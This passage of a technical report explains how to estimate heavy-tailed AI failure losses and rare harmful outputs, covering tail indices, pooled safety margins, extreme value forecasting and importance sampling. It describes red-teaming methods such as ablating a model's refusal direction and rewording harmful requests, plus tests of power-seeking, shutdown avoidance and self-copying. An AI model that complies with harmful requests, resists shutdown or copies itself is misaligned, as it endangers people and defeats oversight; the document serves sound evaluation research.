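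A bounded scale cannot measure how much harm the worst errors do. Every confident fabrication scores about 4, whether the reader ignores it or a hospital acts on it. The shape of the tail also depends on how much harm each point represents. Wang borrowed his measure of slope from earthquake research, where magnitude is a logarithmic scale. If each point on his scale also meant ten times as much harm, the harm would follow a power law with a tail index equal to his slope. The index would be below 1 for 13 of the 21 models, and their average harm would be infinite if the pattern continued without limit. If each point only doubled the harm, the indices would run from about 2 to 4, and the average would be finite for every model. Wang measured how misleading the answers were, so his data are consistent with either assumption.

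Severe errors also differ in kind from mild ones. In the human-rated sample, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to retrieve a fact, and none were fabrications. Among the most severe errors, 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. Mild and severe errors may therefore have different causes, which is a reason for caution about predicting disasters from a record of small errors.

Financial losses would be better evidence because they have no fixed maximum. Insurance claims on Waymo's cars are among the few public records of such losses for an AI system. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. But these figures cover only the number of claims, not their sizes, so they do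 not show whether a few huge claims make up most of the total loss.

Crash reports give some idea of how much severity varies. In 41% of Waymo's reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, about 10.7% of the company's crashes between June 2025 and May 2026 injured someone, and one involved a death. Severity clearly varies a great deal, but one death is too little data to determine the shape of the tail.

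### Many failures from one cause

According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, power outages in San Francisco in December 2025 stopped Waymo's cars in traffic and caused gridlock. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* adds that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but dozens at once can block the streets that a fire engine needs, so the harm may grow faster than the number of failures.

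An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are heavy-tailed. A system that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in 100,000 has about 10 failures a day. If the failures are independent, a day with more than 30 almost never happens. Another system with the same traffic might normally work perfectly, but about once every 1,000 days a faulty update makes 1% of its queries fail for a day. It also averages 10 failures a day, but they arrive 10,000 at a time, and there is a 69% chance that a year-long trial would record none.

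The number of failures also has a limit, because it cannot exceed the number of queries. But that limit rises as more people use the system, and a trial with 1,000 users cannot produce an incident that affects a million. The flooding defect was in the software of 3,791 cars, whereas a defect in one driver's habits is limited to that driver.

Backup arrangements can have the same weakness. Koopman points out that a power cut may cause many cars to need help from remote assistants at once, when there are only enough staff for an ordinary day. A developer that relies on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes has the same problem if a bad update multiplies the cases they must check.

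### Testing the shape of a tail

The quickest test is for the developer to plot the share of past losses above each size, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −α, while an exponential distribution curves downward more and more steeply. LibreTexts' *Heavy tailed distributions* uses a similar plot for the frequency of avalanches by size and duration, and the points lie nearly on a straight line for values between 1 and 100. Many other distributions also look straight over a range that short, and the far end of the line, which matters most, usually has only a handful of points.

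The Hill estimate gives a number for the tail index. It uses only the k largest losses and compares each with a threshold x₀, usually the next largest loss:

α ≈ k / (sum of ln(xᵢ / x₀))

Suppose a company's six largest losses from AI failures are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 million dollars. With the smallest as the threshold, the logarithms of the other five losses' ratios to it add up to 5.66, so the estimated tail index is 5/5.66, or 0.88. That implies an infinite average loss. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.8, and without the 20-million-dollar incident the estimate would have been 1.5, which implies a finite average. To know the index to within 10%, the company would need nearly 400 losses above the threshold. It also has to set the threshold high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which may follow a different pattern, but low enough to leave sufficient data.

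Likelihood comparison identifies which of several distributions makes the observed data most probable. Wang used this method, penalized distributions with more adjustable parameters, and used Vuong's test to check whether the best distribution's lead could be due to chance. The method can only pick the best of the distributions being compared. It also gives every observation equal weight, so the result depends largely on the many small errors.

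*ERRORQUAKE* had far more data than most developers will ever have on serious incidents, and it still ran into these problems. A typical model made about 5,500 errors, but only 171 were above the cutoff that Wang used to estimate the slope of its tail. One model had 41. The choice of cutoff also reversed one of the findings. Larger models had heavier tails with the default method (a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope), but lighter tails when the cutoff was fixed at 1.5 points (+0.84). Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small errors, but a higher share of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. This is plausible, but it means that whether larger models have heavier tails depends on where the tail begins.

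Predictions of severe errors were less accurate. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and extrapolated to severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions.

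No statistic removes the basic difficulty that two distributions can be identical up to the largest loss seen so far and completely different beyond it. In *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2023) explain that tests on continuous quantities are practical only with some assumptions about the distribution. For losses, the hazard rate is the chance that a loss that has reached a certain size goes no further. It stays constant under an exponential distribution and falls as losses get larger when the tail is heavier. Anyone who reports a tail index should therefore state the assumptions, the number of extreme points, and how much the result changes without the largest one.

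### Reasons to doubt a power law

The sceptics have a good case. A pure power law is not the best fit for any of the 21 models in *ERRORQUAKE*, and Llama 3 8B is an exception to the pattern in the jailbreaking data. Koopman's argument does not depend on a power law, because many unrelated, moderately harmful failures can make a system unacceptable even if no single failure is enormous.

Sceptics can also point out that real losses are finite. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so neither can have an infinite average loss. How much a cap limits the average depends on the tail index. Suppose losses start at 1 unit and follow a power law up to a cap. With an index of 1, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million raises the average loss from about 8 to 15. With an index of 0.5, the average rises from 62 to about 2,000, so it depends almost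 entirely on the cap, which few people can estimate. A company's own cap is also a poor guide to the harm to everyone else.

For moderate targets the argument may not matter much. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normal, also has a heavy tail, but its mean and variance are finite. The table compares it with a power law of index 2, after matching the two at the losses exceeded one time in 10 and one time in 100:

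| Chance of a larger loss | Loss under the power law | Loss under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 145 |

A developer with a few hundred past losses would struggle to tell these distributions apart, and would not need to for a 99% target. But at one in a million, they differ by a factor of seven. A developer with a target that strict is relying far more on the choice of distribution than on the data, and a power law is the more cautious choice.

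## What a heavy tail does to a pooled margin

The normal method pools the standard deviations and applies a normal coverage factor. If an error has a heavy tail but all the variances are finite, the pooling rule still works, but the coverage factor can be wrong. The pooling rule also fails if an error has a tail index below 2, because that error has no finite standard deviation.

### The right spread with the wrong coverage factor

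Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a good example of the milder case. It resembles a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails follow a power law with an index of 3, so its variance is finite. Once the distribution has been scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = 1/2 − (arctan x + x / (1 + x²)) / π

The table compares the coverage factors for this distribution with those for a normal distribution. The last column gives the chance that an error from this distribution exceeds the normal margin.

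| Target | Normal factor | Factor for the t-distribution | Chance of exceeding the normal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.36 | 3.3% instead of 5% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.62 | 1.4% instead of 1% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 5.90 | 0.64% instead of 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 12.8 | 0.38% instead of 0.01% |

The normal margin is too large at 95%, about right at 98%, and far too small at 99.9%. It is too large at 95% because a few huge errors account for much of the variance, so the other errors are smaller than they would be under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

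These factors assume that the standard deviation is known exactly and that the errors themselves have a heavy tail, whereas the t-based factors in the measurement guide allow for an uncertain standard deviation.

In the running example, the elicitation gap has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. If its error has the shape of this t-distribution, it alone needs a margin of 0.8 × 5.90 = 4.72 doublings at 99.9%, excluding biases. The normal method gives only 3.45 doublings for all three errors together. The next table adds the biases back and keeps the measurement and growth errors normally distributed.

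| Target | Margin if all three errors are normal | Margin if the elicitation error has the t-shape |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| 99% | 4.10 | 4.16 |
| 99.9% | 4.95 | 6.48 |
| 99.99% | 5.66 | 11.9 |

With a 32-hour threshold and a 99.9% target, the highest acceptable measurement falls from 1 hour 2 minutes to about 21 minutes. The pooled standard deviation is 1.118 in both columns.

Rare shocks can cause the same problem without a power-law tail, as the broken safeguard did. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity*, give an example with two independent losses. Each is normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that 0.9% of the time a shock adds 10. Each loss alone needs a margin of 3.1 at 99%, because the shock falls within the 1% of cases the margin can miss. Together they need 9.8, because the chance of at least one shock is 1.8%. The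 normal method would set the combined margin at 4.7.

### When the standard deviations stop pooling

Any finite set of numbers has a standard deviation, so a developer can calculate one even when the true variance is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) therefore warn in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that a finite figure from a sample is no evidence that the true one is finite. A standard deviation that keeps rising as the record gets longer suggests that the true variance is infinite. A record 100 times as long typically has a standard deviation about twice as large if the tail index is 1.5, and about ten times as large if the index is 1.

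Some errors with infinite variance still follow a simple pooling rule. Stable distributions are a family in which the sum of independent errors has the same shape as each error, only wider. The normal distribution is the member with an index of 2. For stable errors that are symmetric about zero and have the same index α, the rule in Ibragimov and Walden (2007), *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, amounts to

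pooled width = (w₁^α + w₂^α + w₃^α)^(1/α)

Each w measures width and is defined even when the standard deviation is not. At an index of 2, the pooled width is the root-sum-of-squares of the individual widths. For the running example's widths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the pooled width is 1.12 at an index of 2, 1.33 at 1.5, 1.9 at 1 and 5.65 at 0.5. At an index of 1, the widths add up as they would for perfectly correlated normal errors, even though these errors are independent. Below 1, the pooled width is greater than the sum of the individual widths.

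### One large error behind an extreme total

Suppose two independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, add up to 6. If they are normal, two errors of 3 are about 8,000 times as likely as one error of 6 and one of 0. If they have the t-shape above, the 6 and the 0 are about seven times as likely as the two 3s. An extreme total of heavy-tailed errors usually comes from a single huge error, rather than from several fairly large ones at once as it does with normal errors.

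Mathematicians call this the principle of the single big jump. For large enough x, the chance that the total exceeds x is almost the same as the chance that the largest term alone does. The principle applies to independent losses with the same power-law or lognormal distribution, and to some stretched exponentials. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, apply it to banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or human error. They cite Barings, a British bank that went bankrupt in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid positions that lost £625 million. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) checks the principle numerically for power laws by comparing sums with their largest terms.

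The principle leads directly to a scaling rule. For a large x, the chance that at least one of n independent errors exceeds x is about n times the chance that a given one does. With a power law of index α and minimum m, this gives

P(total > x) ≈ n × (m / x)^α

Setting this equal to the acceptable exceedance probability ε and solving for x gives

x ≈ n^(1/α) × m / ε^(1/α)

The part after the multiplication sign is the margin for one error, so n errors need a margin n^(1/α) times as large. For four errors, this factor is 1.6 when the index α is 3, 2 when α is 2, 4 when α is 1, and 16 when α is 0.5.

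The factor of 1.6 is smaller than the factor of 2 for four normal errors, but it multiplies a much larger margin. At 99.9%, a single error with the t-shape needs 5.90 standard deviations, so the rule gives about 9.4 for four of them, compared with 6.2 for four normal errors. The true figure is a little higher than 9.4 because the three smaller errors also vary.

Pooling many errors does not remove the problem. Under the central limit theorem, the total's distribution approaches a normal one much more slowly in the far tail than in the middle. By the same rule, the sum of 100 errors with the t-shape exceeds 3.72 pooled standard deviations about 0.04% of the time, four times as often as a normal total would. Böcker and Klüppelberg therefore warn against square-root scaling in the far tail, even when the variance is finite.

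Their formula for total losses over a period has the same exponent. If incidents occur at a steady average rate and their costs follow a power law, a period four times as long needs a margin 4^(1/α) times as large. Four times as much use has the same effect if incidents rise in proportion. Far in the tail, the margin depends on the average number of incidents but not on their tendency to cluster, provided that their costs are independent. When one faulty update causes 10,000 failures, the costs are not independent, so an analyst should count the whole batch as a single incident.

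The margin also becomes extremely sensitive to the tail index. Böcker and Klüppelberg calculate the ratio of the 99.9% margin for a year's total loss to the most likely size of that year's largest single loss. The ratio is 524 at an index of 1.2, 2,000 at 1 and 15,496 at 0.8. An analyst could not distinguish between these three indices from most records of AI incidents.

Dependence can break the principle. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how strong the dependence can be before the principle fails when the terms share an underlying cause. In the extreme case, four errors are always equal, so an extreme total comes from all four at once and the margin is exactly four times that of one error. That factor is larger than under independence when the index is above 1, but much smaller at an index of 0.5, where independent errors give a factor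 of 16. Chen and Wang report a similar result for a family of positively dependent losses, where stronger dependence makes extreme totals less likely if the mean is infinite and more likely if it is finite.

### Why spreading a risk can make it worse

A company could give all its work to one AI model or divide it equally among four. If the models fail independently and the harm is proportional to the work each one does, dividing the work is normally safer. Far in the tail, the margin for four quarter-sized risks is n^(1/α) / n times the margin for one full-sized risk:

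| Tail index | Margin after dividing the work among four models |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 times as large |
| 2 | 0.5 times as large |
| 1 | The same |
| 0.5 | 4 times as large |

In work from 2004 and 2005, the economist Rustam Ibragimov proved that for symmetric stable risks with an index below 1, spreading the exposure raises the chance of exceeding any positive loss. *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (Ibragimov, 2009) shows that the usual advice to diversify still holds for moderately heavy tails and reverses only for extremely heavy ones.

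In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) raised the problem for banks, which were then building models to set aside capital for operational losses. According to Chen and Wang, an earlier analysis of banks' losses had estimated tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean, in six of eight business lines, and later studies put the index for losses from cyber incidents at 0.6 to 0.7. When losses have an infinite mean, a single loss may ruin a bank even if it spreads its activities widely.

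Symmetric risks are a poor model of accidents because they can be gains as well as losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved the same reversal for power-law losses with an index of 1 or less, which are always positive. In their explanation, someone who shares risks bears less of each loss but bears losses more often. When the tail is heavy enough, a fraction of a huge loss is still huge, so the greater frequency outweighs the smaller share.

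When the tail is heavy enough, averaging two losses can make an extreme result more likely. If losses have a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 0.5, a single loss exceeds 100 with a probability of 10%, and the average of two exceeds 100 with a probability of √199 / 100, or 14%. With an index of 3, averaging makes an extreme result much less likely. A single loss exceeds 10 one time in 1,000, and the average of two exceeds 10 about once in 3,000.

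A cap on losses doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the example with an index of 0.5, capping each loss at 200 changes neither the 10% nor the 14%, so splitting the work still makes a loss above 100 more likely. But with the cap, splitting reduces the chance of losing more than 190 from 7% to less than 1%, because both models' losses would have to be close to the cap. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves more generally that the reversal persists at a given probability level if the caps are high enough.

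Ibragimov and Walden calculated loss caps that are certain to be high enough for symmetric stable risks with an index of 0.85. For two risks and a 99% target, the cap is almost 2,700 times the margin for one risk. They used rough bounds and caution that much lower caps may be enough. They also note that a sufficiently risk-averse decision-maker will still prefer to spread bounded risks, because spreading always helps with the worst outcomes.

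So whether to split the work depends on the limit. In this example, a company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 100 should not split it, but a regulator who cares most about the largest possible disaster should want it split.

Part of this conflict exists without heavy tails. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that spreading independent risks always raises the chance of exceeding small enough losses. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 million, dividing the work between them makes some loss nearly twice as likely, but usually halves its size. When the mean is finite, a lower chance of larger losses offsets this, so the average loss stays the same and losses vary less. Under the conditions Vincent identifies for infinite means, spreading the risks raises the chance of exceeding a loss of any size.

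### Normal errors in doublings and heavy-tailed harm

Errors can be perfectly normal on a log scale and still produce heavy-tailed harm on the ordinary scale. Suppose the logarithm of a loss is normal with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. About two times in three, the loss is between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. The ratio of the mean to the median is

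mean / median = e^(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here s is ln 10, or 2.30, so the mean is about 14 times the median.

About seven in eight losses are below this mean. The worst 1% of losses contribute roughly half of it, so the average of a few dozen past losses usually underestimates it by a lot. The mean is also very sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation is 1.2 factors of ten instead of 1, the mean is about 45 times the median instead of 14.

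A margin expressed in doublings is still valid. If the true value stays within the margin 95% of the time on the log scale, it also does so on the ordinary scale, because the conversion preserves the order of the values. But comparing the median with a limit on expected harm becomes more misleading as the spread widens. In this example, a system whose median harm is a tenth of the limit has expected harm 1.4 times the limit.

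If the errors on the log scale are not normal, the expected harm can be infinite. For example, if an error measured in doublings of harm has an exponential distribution, the harm itself follows a power law. In the illustration by Bova and colleagues described earlier, tests underestimate a system's true level of danger by two levels on average, and the shortfall is exponentially distributed. If each level meant twice the harm, the harm would follow a power law with an index of 0.72. Its mean would be infinite, as it is whenever the average shortfall is at least 1.44 doublings.

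A t-distribution is even worse. If the elicitation error, measured in doublings of ability, follows one and harm is proportional to ability, the expected harm is infinite no matter how small the standard deviation. A developer who suspects such an error can still set a margin on ability, but should not rely on a calculation of expected harm, even with a cap.

### Perrier's model of threshold crossings

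Heavy-tailed harm might also come from a sudden change in the system itself. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a theoretical model of this but no data. In the model, a control parameter, which could be computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. The system is stable and causes no loss while the parameter is below a critical value, but above that value it jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is essentially the chance of crossing the critical value, and that the losses roughly follow a power law.

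The argument relies on two conflicting assumptions. Let u be the distance past the critical value. The proof first assumes that the system's state grows without bound as u approaches zero from above, but later uses a state that starts small and grows as a power of u.

If the state is largest just past the critical value, larger losses require a smaller u, meaning that the control parameter must land closer to the critical value. The probability that u falls in a narrow range just above zero is roughly proportional to the width of that range, so large losses follow a power law for almost any distribution of the control parameter. As the size of the loss increases, its probability falls towards zero, while the probability of crossing the critical value stays the same, so a large loss is not equivalent to a crossing.

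If the state grows with the control parameter u, a large loss requires a large u. Perrier's theorem needs the required distance to shrink to zero as losses grow, but the formula in the proof makes it grow without limit. The tail of the losses then depends on the tail of u. In the paper's main example, the state grows as √u, so if the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to u. A normally distributed u would then give losses with a normal tail, and getting a power-law tail would require assuming that u already has one.

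The example also doesn't produce a jump. Its energy function, x³ − αx, has a stable state only when α is positive, and that state grows smoothly from zero. The model instead requires a stable state that disappears when the parameter crosses the critical value.

If a loss can occur only when some parameter crosses its critical value, the chance of a large loss is still at most the chance of that crossing, whatever the shape of the tail. A developer who could identify the parameter and keep it well below its critical value would not need to know the tail index. Perrier leaves open what the parameter would be in a real AI system.

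### What a short record hides

The most extreme 1% of errors account for about 36% of the variance in a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 8% in a normal distribution. A record of ten past errors from this t-distribution has a 90% chance of containing none from that extreme 1%, in which case the variance calculated from it is on average 35% too low. For a strict target, the developer's margin is then too small because both the standard deviation and the normal coverage factor that multiplies it are too small.

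In the remaining records, one extreme error can make the standard deviation much too large, but leaving it out as an outlier brings back the first problem. The developer in the opening example faced this choice with the error of 0.16.

Reading the margin directly from the largest past errors isn't reliable either. In simulations, Daníelsson and colleagues found that such estimates are often wrong in small samples because they depend on just a few observations. A heavier-tailed distribution can look safer than a lighter-tailed one by chance. Pooling can also appear to increase risk where in theory it reduces it, such as far in the tail of the power laws they studied with an index above 1.

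### Where the normal method is good enough

For a target between 95% and 99%, the normal method often works well even if one error has a fairly heavy tail. In the running example, giving the elicitation error the t-shape changed the margin by 0.13 doublings at 95% and 0.06 at 99%. Correlation matters much more at these targets. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors adds 0.72 doublings at 95%.

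This holds only if the variances are finite, the margin is measured in doublings, and no rare event, such as a broken safeguard, has a probability close to the one the developer will accept. Known bounds on an error also help, because an error that cannot exceed two or three standard deviations has no far tail.

At 99.9%, the tail matters about as much as the correlations. Giving only the elicitation error a t-distribution raises the margin from 4.95 doublings to 6.48, while a correlation of 0.5 between all three normal errors raises it to 6.32. A developer with a target this strict has to justify its assumptions about both the tail and the correlations, and ten past errors are too few to justify either.

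## Estimating rare failures from evaluation data

A developer can run the system thousands or millions of times before release and record how often it fails, so it has far more than ten past errors from which to estimate failure rates. With that much data, it can estimate the tail from the most extreme observations, without assuming a shape for the whole distribution.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many observations. Let S(x) be the chance that one observation exceeds x. The largest of n independent observations stays below x only if every one of them does, and the chance of that is

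(1 − S(x))^n ≈ e^(−n × S(x))

when S(x) is small. The largest value therefore depends almost entirely on the part of the tail where n × S(x) is around 1. Two distributions with the same tail and completely different middles will have nearly the same largest values.

As the number of observations grows, the distribution of the largest one often settles into a fixed shape, apart from changes in location and scale. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, that shape must belong to one of three families. The largest of 10,000 observations is also the largest of 100 maxima, each from a batch of 100. The limiting shape must therefore stay the same, again apart from location and scale, when we take the largest of several values drawn from it, and only these three families meet that condition.

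| Family | Tail of the single observations | Effect of ten times as many observations on the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thinner than any power law, such as an exponential or normal tail | Adds a fixed amount if the tail is exponential |
| Fréchet | Power law with index α | Multiplies it by about 10^(1/α) |
| Weibull | Ends at a fixed maximum | Moves it closer to the maximum |

The theory requires observations that come from the same distribution and are at least nearly independent. The tail must also be regular enough that the distribution of the largest value, suitably rescaled, converges as the sample grows. The hardest condition to check is that the sample reaches far enough into the tail. In the earlier example with one bad query in 10,000, the largest values in a sample of 1,000 would probably show no sign of the bad queries.

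### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this theory to language models. For each test query, the method uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses will pass most tests, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one that produces it once in a billion.

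Because a probability cannot exceed 1, they first convert it to a score that has no upper limit:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that the highest scores behave like those in the Gumbel family. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. Converting back to probabilities gives

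−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and the fitted line determines C and k.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−3. The exponent halves between one query in 100 and one in 1,000, so it halves again with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 then has a probability above 10^−1.5, or 3%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 18%. If the developer sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries, it would have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A deployment of 100,000 queries would produce a little over one failure on average.

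The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base models behind them. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

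| Quantity forecast | Typical error using the ten highest scores | Typical error using a normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The normal fit does badly because ordinary queries determine its shape. It also tends to err in the dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. But the extreme-value method is still imprecise. Its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but its average error was a factor of 47, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by much more than that. With more data, the typical error fell from a factor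 of about 105 with 100 queries to 22 with 1,000.

A second test used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model what role to play) and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 when no prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of such an answer above one half. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

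The chemical and biological tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a developer can read from the model's output probabilities without sampling. But a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The typical error for the worst query was only a factor of 1.5, though so few samples could detect only fairly large probabilities.

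The method's most important limitation is that it assumes deployed queries resemble the evaluated ones. Jones and colleagues studied only increases in the number of queries, not changes in the kind of query, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial, and updating the forecast during deployment. They caution that a forecast based on ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to show the true tail. They give no uncertainty intervals. Their longest extrapolation was by a factor of 900, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployed ones requires a factor of a million.

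### Steering the samples towards failures

Finding the elicitation probability for harmful answers in general requires many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27%. More sampling also changed which models looked safer.

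Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model that fails much more often, and then corrects for how much more likely the alteration made each response:

estimate = (1/k) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over the harmful responses

Here k is the total number of responses, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the same probability for the altered model.

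Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration makes all harmful responses more likely by the same factor, each one counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002 of a failure. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

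Angell and colleagues made the altered model by partly removing a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. This makes the model more willing to comply. If the change is too strong, the altered model gives harmful responses that the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate erratic. They therefore blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original partway through a response, and searched for the settings with the lowest expected error.

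The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and produced matching estimates. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. However, the benchmark was 10,000 plain samples per query, which cannot confirm probabilities much smaller than one in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave an estimate of 5 × 10^−12, which is too small to check by plain sampling.

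The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low in most runs. In the example above, suppose 90% of the original model's harmful probability lies in a type of response that the altered model gives only once in 10,000 samples. A run of 500 samples will miss this type 95% of the time, and its estimate will then be ten times too low. In the remaining runs, the estimate will usually be about 18 times too high. The low estimates will look consistent, so their spread won't reveal the error.

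Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to reduce this problem by retraining the altered model in small steps, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of failing. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which they had reliable reference values. On their easiest events to verify, those with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, errors at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of 16. They also warn that one cannot prove from the correction factors in a sample that it includes every important way of failing. Their two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

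### New wordings of known requests

A precise estimate of the probability of harm for one query can still be wrong for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 14% for the worst rewording.

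They then divided the resulting 7,725 queries at random, using 30% to forecast the other 70%. Let F be the share of evaluated queries whose probability of harm is at or below some level. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is

1 − F^n

For example, if 3 of about 2,300 evaluated queries exceed the level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 73%. Angell and colleagues found that forecasts reliably matched outcomes at several levels.

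This test is easier than it seems because each request has 25 rewordings, and a random split almost always puts some of them on both sides. The forecast was therefore for new wordings of familiar requests. A stricter test would keep all rewordings of a request on the same side. The formula also uses the evaluated queries directly, without one of the three extreme-value families. If no evaluated query exceeds the level, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. To forecast beyond the worst query in the test, a developer needs an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, which could use these estimates in place of fixed sentences.

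### Failures concentrated in a few inputs

Importance sampling can also guide the choice of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models, taking the majority answer from several attempts at each version.

A single value often caused most of the failures. In one problem, gpt-oss-20b had to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, and 82% of its failures occurred when the fraction was 2/7. It repeatedly calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on another problem and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third.

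When failures cluster like this, testing the bad values more often greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose 1% of inputs fail a tenth of the time and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random tests, the developer expects one failure. If it draws half its tests from that 1%, it expects 50 failures, and counts each as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure to correct for the oversampling. The estimate still averages 0.1% and is as precise as one from about 50,000 random tests.

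The developer does not know in advance which input values tend to produce failures. Kim and colleagues found them with the cross-entropy method, which starts with random inputs, shifts towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats. They also kept drawing 10% to 50% of inputs at random, which limits how much a single failure can affect the estimate and leaves some chance of finding failures at other values.

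In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision. In most cases it cut the number of tests by more than half, but there was almost no reduction for Gemini on a problem where it failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were spread out. The team knew the failure rate almost exactly, and reported reductions only for settings in which the 99% intervals contained that rate about 99% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the true rate cannot filter the results this way.

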